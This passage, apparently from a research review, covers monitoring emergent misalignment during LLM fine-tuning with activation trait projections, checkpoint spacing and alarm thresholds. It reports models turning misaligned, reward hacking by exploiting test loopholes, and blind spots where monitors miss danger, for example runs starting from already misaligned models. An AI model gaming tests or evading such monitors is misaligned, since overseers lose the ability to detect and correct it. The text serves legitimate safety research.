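| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.0% | about 31% | 16.3% / 0.6% |

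Fine-tuning LLaMA on safe answers produced nearly three-quarters of the shift but no misaligned answers. Without a control, that run would look dangerous. The monitor distinguished the two conditions fairly well because it used the pattern of all seven readings. Across all checkpoints, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and falsely flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The six checkpoints it missed had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the 6% threshold.

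In this experiment, even after division by the original activation length, LLaMA's benign shift was 0.40 to 0.43, larger than the dangerous shifts in the other three models. Normalised shifts can be plotted together, but a single alarm threshold would not work for all four models.

Kaplan found the same problem with individual traits. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with either correct or subtly harmful answers. Replacing all the correct answers with harmful ones raised the power-seeking reading by 43 thousandths of the original activation length. But training on the correct answers alone moved that reading about twice as far, without making the model act more self-interested. Kaplan concludes that the readings are "sensitive but not specific".

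He therefore used the model trained on correct advice as the baseline. For a trajectory, the equivalent is to subtract the benign run's change from the harmful run's change at each step:

$$\Delta s_k^{\text{content}} = \Delta s_k^{\text{harmful}} - \Delta s_k^{\text{benign}}$$

This difference estimates what the harmful content added, but it can hide real changes that both runs share. In exploratory results, Kaplan's correct-advice training reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Some of the benign run's shift may reflect this loss of caution, which subtraction would hide. Plotting both runs as well as their difference keeps such shared changes visible.

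The harmful and benign conditions also each need more than one seed. Kaplan compared two runs that differed only in their seed, and for some traits the gap between them reached roughly a fifth of the full shift. Drawing a new sample of test prompts moved the readings by just 1% to 3%. Error bars based on prompts alone would therefore make a small difference between the conditions look far more certain than it is.

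### When one movement looks like several

Trait directions overlap, so seven rising or falling curves don't necessarily mean seven separate changes in character. If the directions for traits A and B have a cosine of 0.5, moving one unit along A raises the projection onto A by 1.0 and the projection onto B by 0.5.

In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, the directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility have, on average, positive cosines with each other and negative cosines with the directions for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. A single movement away from the first group could therefore lower the projections onto those four directions and raise the projections onto the other three.

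This overlap also inflates the share of variation on the main axis. If seven readings were independent and varied equally, each axis would hold about 14%. For a more realistic baseline, Nghiem and colleagues replaced each checkpoint's activation shift with a random one of the same length, projected it onto the same seven overlapping directions and repeated this 1,000 times. In 5% of the repetitions, the main axis held more than 54.5% of the variation. The observed 78.6% is well above that, but the gap is much smaller than the gap from 14%.

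They then removed the effect of the overlap with Gram whitening. Let $G$ be the table of cosines between the trait directions, with ones on its diagonal, and let $\Delta$ be the list of seven trait shifts. The whitened shifts are

$$\tilde\Delta = G^{-1/2}\Delta$$

In the example with A and B, whitening turns the readings (1.0, 0.5) into about (0.97, 0.26). The activation moved only one unit, but the original pair has a length of 1.12 because it counts shared movement twice. Whitening removes this double counting, so the whitened pair has a length of exactly one.

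However, whitening doesn't recover the "true" trait changes. The second whitened value is still 0.26, although the movement was entirely along A. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ instead would give (1, 0), but that assumes A and B are the right components to divide the movement into. We can't determine from geometry alone whether a model became less honest, less harmless or generally worse in a way that affects both readings.

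| Model | Share on main axis before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 84.6% | 67.2% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen | 91.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemma | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| All four together | 78.6% | 56.9% |

Within each model, one axis still dominates after whitening. The combined share falls further, to below that of every individual model, which suggests that the models' main axes differ more once the overlap is gone. The 56.9% isn't comparable with the 54.5% from the random shifts, because that check used unwhitened readings.

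Nghiem and colleagues also analysed the activation shifts directly, without any trait directions. The main axis accounted for 37% to 78% of the variation within each model, whereas in 95% of the random repetitions it accounted for at most 24%. So the concentration is real, but this analysis doesn't show whether the axis relates to alignment or to fine-tuning in general.

### One direction or seven

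Runs that move the same distance along one axis can still behave differently. Nghiem and colleagues describe two LLaMA runs that both moved about 0.49 along the main axis. The run trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers, and the run trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. Their seven-trait profiles differed, so a monitor that used all seven readings had information that the main axis alone did not provide.

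The comparison with the evil direction is less straightforward, because the headline results pair the seven traits with a random forest and the evil direction with ridge regression:

| Reading | Statistical model | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Evil direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
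| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil direction | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |

With ridge regression, the seven-trait profile and the evil direction rank checkpoints about equally well. The profile outperforms the evil direction with the random forest, which can use thresholds and combinations of readings that a linear model can't.

Even then, the differences in extraction and readout described earlier, rather than the number of directions, could explain much of the gap between the evil direction and the full profile. When Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration runs to decide which to drop, honesty was the last one left. A random forest using honesty alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, although they don't report its false-alarm rate.

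Choosing a small set of traits by name would still be risky. A plausible set of harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including all of those in LLaMA. The most useful traits also varied from model to model. Sycophancy was among the three least useful in all four models, so the monitor's accuracy is little evidence that its sycophancy curve measures sycophancy.

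## Checkpoint spacing, training length and the timing of a shift

A trajectory has values only at the checkpoints, and the lines between them are guesses. Suppose a projection jumps by 3 at step 43, and the researcher measures it only at steps 40 and 50. The plot will show a slope of 0.3 per step, just as it would if the projection had risen steadily. The researcher can tell that the change happened between steps 40 and 50, but not how long it took.

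Averaging can make a sudden jump look gradual. If three runs with different seeds jump at steps 20, 40 and 60, their mean climbs in three smaller stages. The same happens when projections for different prompts jump at different steps, so it's worth plotting single runs and groups of prompts before calling a shift gradual.

Closer spacing narrows the interval in which a shift could have occurred, but it also creates more chances for noise to push a reading over a threshold. Nghiem and colleagues' behavioural test classifies a checkpoint as dangerous if at least five of its 72 answers are misaligned. A model with a constant misalignment rate of 3% would reach that threshold about 6.5% of the time. The probability of reaching it at least once is 49% over ten independent readings and 97% over 50. Requiring two consecutive readings at or above the threshold reduces the ten-reading figure to about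 4%, but it delays the detection of every real shift by one checkpoint.

### Steps, examples seen and log scales

Step counts from different studies aren't directly comparable, because a step can process anywhere from a handful of examples to more than a hundred. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed medical and mathematical data and had GPT-4.1-mini judge its answers throughout. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful and safe financial advice in alternating phases and tracked the LoRA weights. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score how the models completed unfinished sentences.

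| Study | Readout | Steps between readings | Examples between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | Trait projections at the final prompt token; judged answers | 10 | About 160 |
| Park and colleagues | Judged answers | 2 | About 35, assuming one pass over the data |
| Rao and colleagues | LoRA weights; judged answers less often | 5 | About 40 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Judged sentence completions | 5 | 640 |

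Two of these studies report a checkpoint every 5 steps, but Schreiber and Goldstein's models saw 16 times as many examples in that interval as Rao and colleagues' did. The steps that Schreiber and Goldstein list in their results, such as 8, 12 and 28, fit a spacing of 4 steps better, which would still mean 512 examples between checkpoints.

Measuring training length in examples rather than steps corrects for batch size, but not for other differences such as repeated data and learning rate. Two passes over 1,000 examples aren't the same as one pass over 2,000, and doubling the learning rate can make a model move further on the same data. Within one training configuration, steps and examples give curves of the same shape, so the choice matters mainly when comparing studies.

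Another option is to space the readings on a log scale, for example at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128. This takes nine readings and dates any onset to within a factor of two. An onset at step 6 falls in a 4-step window, whereas one at step 100 falls in a 64-step window. Log spacing therefore suits runs that change mostly at the start, but is poor for catching a late change.

Whether to plot on a log axis is a separate decision from how to space the checkpoints. A log axis can make a projection that rises by the same amount at every step look as if it accelerates, because the second half of the run takes up only the width of one doubling. Step 0 can't be shown on a log axis, so the plot needs a break or a separate mark for the original model.

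Some evidence suggests taking more readings than usual in the first few steps. Nadaf calculated how strongly the first training update would push the model towards a misaligned answer on each of 75 groups of prompts. The strength of this push predicted how far the model's preference between fixed answers later moved on each group, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The relation had almost the same slope at step 20 as at step 375, so the pattern across prompts had formed by step 20, and a first reading at step 50 would have been too late to show it forming.

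The forecast would be a poor warning of a shift, though, because it mostly identified prompts whose outputs were easy to change. It also concerns output probabilities rather than trait projections.

### Whether the alarm comes first

A monitor would be most useful if activations shifted before behaviour did. Nghiem and colleagues tested for this early shift in the 24 held-back runs in which the misalignment rate rose above 6%. They compared the first checkpoint at which the measured rate crossed 6% with the first at which their monitor's predicted rate did. The predicted rate crossed earlier in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. Its mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero.

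With readings 10 steps apart, a lead or lag shorter than 10 steps can be recorded as "the same checkpoint". Closer readings could equally reveal a short lead or a short lag in many of those 16 runs.

Judging by the published error counts, all four early alarms came from runs on risky financial advice, three with LLaMA and one with Qwen. Three of the four late alarms came from Gemma's runs on subtle misinformation. Someone starting a new run therefore couldn't know whether to expect an early alarm or a late one.

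The monitor's five false alarms are a better argument for it, because all of them occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold and none occurred in the 12 runs that stayed safe. But five checkpoints from two combinations of model and dataset are too few to conclude that the monitor would regularly give early warning. Nghiem and colleagues themselves describe the monitor as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a behavioural test.

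This result is unsurprising because the monitor was fitted to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect monitor would cross the threshold exactly when behaviour did. To test for early warning, a researcher could fit the monitor to the misalignment rate several checkpoints later and check whether the activations predict that later rate better than the current misalignment rate does.

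Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a forecast of this kind for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems whose test program had known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether given solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them and how a solution might exploit the tests. Scores on these questions rose before hacking became frequent and predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. The forecast used judged answers to direct questions, so it doesn't show that a trait projection would give the same advance warning.

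Lead times also depend on which events a researcher compares. Park and colleagues report that hallucination preceded malicious behaviour by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, in medical training. But they also say that hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malicious behaviour began at steps 14 to 16, which is a lead of only about 12 to 14 steps. The longer figure may be the gap between later points on the two curves, such as their peaks.

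Park and colleagues date the onset of malice in their mathematics runs to steps 160 to 186. This onset date means little, because the malice score stayed below 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method can change how quickly a projection moves. Nghiem and colleagues repeated the training on their three held-out datasets with full fine-tuning and took readings at the same steps. Under LoRA, movement along the main axis of trait drift built up over about 60 steps. Under full fine-tuning, it had levelled off by step 10, the first reading after the start, so the readings can't show whether the rise took one step or ten.

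LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the models in similar directions. On the two datasets that reliably caused misalignment, the cosine similarity between the two methods' seven-trait shifts was at least 0.91, with a median of 0.98. But the same projection reading did not correspond to the same behaviour under both methods. For example, Qwen's misalignment rate on subtle misinformation was 12–18% under LoRA and 28–34% under full fine-tuning.

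Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs therefore underestimated the danger. The two nonlinear versions missed 21.5% and 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, although they ranked checkpoints well, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93. Lowering the random forest's alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced its misses from 21.7% to 8.9%. However, Nghiem and colleagues found that threshold using the test labels, which someone monitoring a new run wouldn't have.

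The comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA doesn't isolate the number of trained weights, because most full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and most LoRA runs used 0.00004. The LoRA adapters also changed only two of the matrices in each attention layer. In a smaller test with one seed per condition, average misalignment rose with adapter rank, from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128, while the direction of drift changed little. Ten steps is a reasonable spacing for Nghiem and colleagues' LoRA runs but much too wide for their full fine-tuning runs. A short pilot run with readings at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 would show whether a new setup needs closer spacing.

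### Long runs

A model can also drift far without becoming misaligned if it is trained for long enough. Nghiem and colleagues trained their four models for 626 steps, about five times as long as usual, on either 5,000 benign examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset or 5,000 examples of risky financial advice. The Alpaca runs never exceeded the 6% misalignment threshold, but an alarm based only on displacement along the main axis flagged about 69% of their checkpoints.

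The new alarm used three inputs: the displacement, the step number and the displacement divided by the step number. A displacement of 0.3 is 0.005 per step after 60 steps but 0.0005 per step after 600, so the same distance can count as fast early drift or slow late drift. A long benign run was also added to the calibration data. The alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in the financial runs. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms in three models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints in Gemma.

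This good result depends on a narrow range of settings. The alarm went off when its estimated probability of danger exceeded 50%. At 40%, it would have falsely flagged 25% of Qwen's Alpaca checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed 26% of LLaMA's dangerous ones. Replacing the single displacement with all seven trait readings worsened the results in some models. A logistic version that included the step number flagged 95% of LLaMA's benign checkpoints.

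A step number also has no fixed meaning outside the configuration used for calibration. If the batch size doubles, step 100 comes after twice as many examples, so an alarm that relies on step numbers would need new calibration runs. Comparing against a matched benign run of the same length avoids this problem.

### Choosing checkpoint 0

Every value on a trajectory is a difference from checkpoint 0, so any trait shift already present there disappears from the curve. Let $s_{\text{clean}}$ be the projection of an earlier, well-behaved version of the model, and $s_{\text{start}}$ the projection at the start of the current run. Then

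$$s_k - s_{\text{start}} = (s_k - s_{\text{clean}}) - (s_{\text{start}} - s_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose the clean model's projection is 2.0, an earlier round of harmful training raised it to 5.0, and the current run ends at 5.4. Measuring from the start of the current run gives a shift of only 0.4, which looks harmless, even though the projection is now 3.4 above the clean model's.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, when calibrated on clean starts, never raised an alarm if training began from an already misaligned model, at any alarm level from 5% to 30%. The subtraction is a likely reason, since a model that starts out misaligned may have little further to move.

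Recalibrating on misaligned starts helped only partly. At alarm levels up to 15%, the new monitor flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones. Its best balance was at an alarm level of about 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. But raising the alarm level also raised the misalignment rate that counted as dangerous, so models with rates between 6% and 22% did not count as dangerous in that result. The result also comes from only nine test runs.

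A flat curve shows only that the model hasn't moved along the trait direction since checkpoint 0. Before a run, a researcher should test the starting model's behaviour and, if an earlier trusted version exists, take the trait direction and the zero point from it. But if that version is a base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions, the difference between it and the later checkpoints will include everything that chat training changed.

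Runs with several phases also need a carefully chosen zero point. Rao and colleagues trained on harmful advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again, and their plots restart the step count at each phase. If the trait projection were also reset to zero at each phase, the plot would show a fall during the safe phase but not whether the model had returned to where it began. Measuring every phase from the same zero point would show both.

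### Claims of sudden transitions

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported a phase transition in emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues describe it as a sharp change between aligned and misaligned regimes in models trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. If such a transition is real, widely spaced checkpoints would make it look gradual.

Rao and colleagues looked for the transition using the same kind of measurement, which tests whether the adapter's weights change course. Let $v_t$ be one of the adapter's weight vectors at step $t$. The measure is the cosine between the paths to its positions five steps later and five steps earlier:

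$$c_t = \frac{(v_{t+5} - v_t)\cdot(v_{t-5} - v_t)}{\lVert v_{t+5} - v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-5} - v_t\rVert}$$

$c_t$ is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse completely. A value near 0 could mean a right-angle turn or that both movements are mostly noise, so Rao and colleagues left out points where the weights had barely moved.

The measure spiked once, around step 200 of the first harmful phase, but the spike didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had no matching spike. The measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether training was making the model safer or more harmful, and the swings grew in later phases.

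This is a fair challenge to the idea of a reproducible signature in the weights, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes in behaviour. Rao and colleagues recorded the weights every 5 steps but describe judging answers only at every 25th checkpoint, so they could easily have missed a brief change in behaviour. They also compare the spike from the rank-1 adapter with a plot of misaligned answers labelled as coming from the rank-32 adapter.

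Rao and colleagues also found that apparent jumps can be misleading. Their misaligned models seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the recovered models misaligned again.

**Evidence from behaviour.** Schreiber and Goldstein found what looks like an abrupt change in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Until step 8, its alignment score stayed close to that of a version trained on secure code. The score then fell sharply. By then, the model had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task with both random seeds. Across the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, an average of 93% of task learning came before the last safe checkpoint.

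They interpret this as a sign of overtraining and recommend stopping early. They also cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided emergent misalignment into behavioural phases and found that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona. But misalignment can also appear earlier. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, it appeared after about 39% of task learning on average, and they couldn't avoid it while keeping 90% of task performance.

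The measured onset also depends on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if its score didn't differ significantly from that of the secure-code version. With fewer prompts, more checkpoints would have counted as safe. With 500 to 640 examples between readings, a change that looks sharp could also be gradual. In Park and colleagues' medical runs, malice appeared after roughly 300 examples, which would fit inside a single interval. They judged answers much more often, and conclude in the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* that misalignment "evolves gradually with detectable precursor signals".

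Thresholds can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose answers' alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and training lowers the mean from 60 to 50, 40 and 30 over successive readings. The share of answers scoring below 30 goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%, so the misalignment rate rises by more each time even though the mean falls steadily. Nadaf found that a judge model's scores clustered on about ten values, which makes such rates even coarser.

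A trait projection is continuous, so it avoids this problem. The closest evidence for trait projections comes from Nghiem and colleagues' LoRA curves, which climb over about six readings instead of jumping between two. This suggests that the transition in those models took at least 10 steps, although the published curves average three seeds, which could hide jumps that happened at different times in each seed. Their full fine-tuning curves can't show how abrupt the shift was, because most of the movement happened before the first reading.

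Saving the model at every step lets a researcher locate a shift most precisely. This is practical with LoRA because only the adapter needs to be stored. For Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter like the ones Nghiem and colleagues trained takes up about 14 megabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the full model. The researcher can first measure the projection at every tenth checkpoint and then return to the interval with the largest change. If the projection crosses a chosen level only once in that interval, a binary search finds the crossing in at most four more measurements. Measuring all nine intermediate checkpoints also shows whether the projection changed suddenly or gradually.
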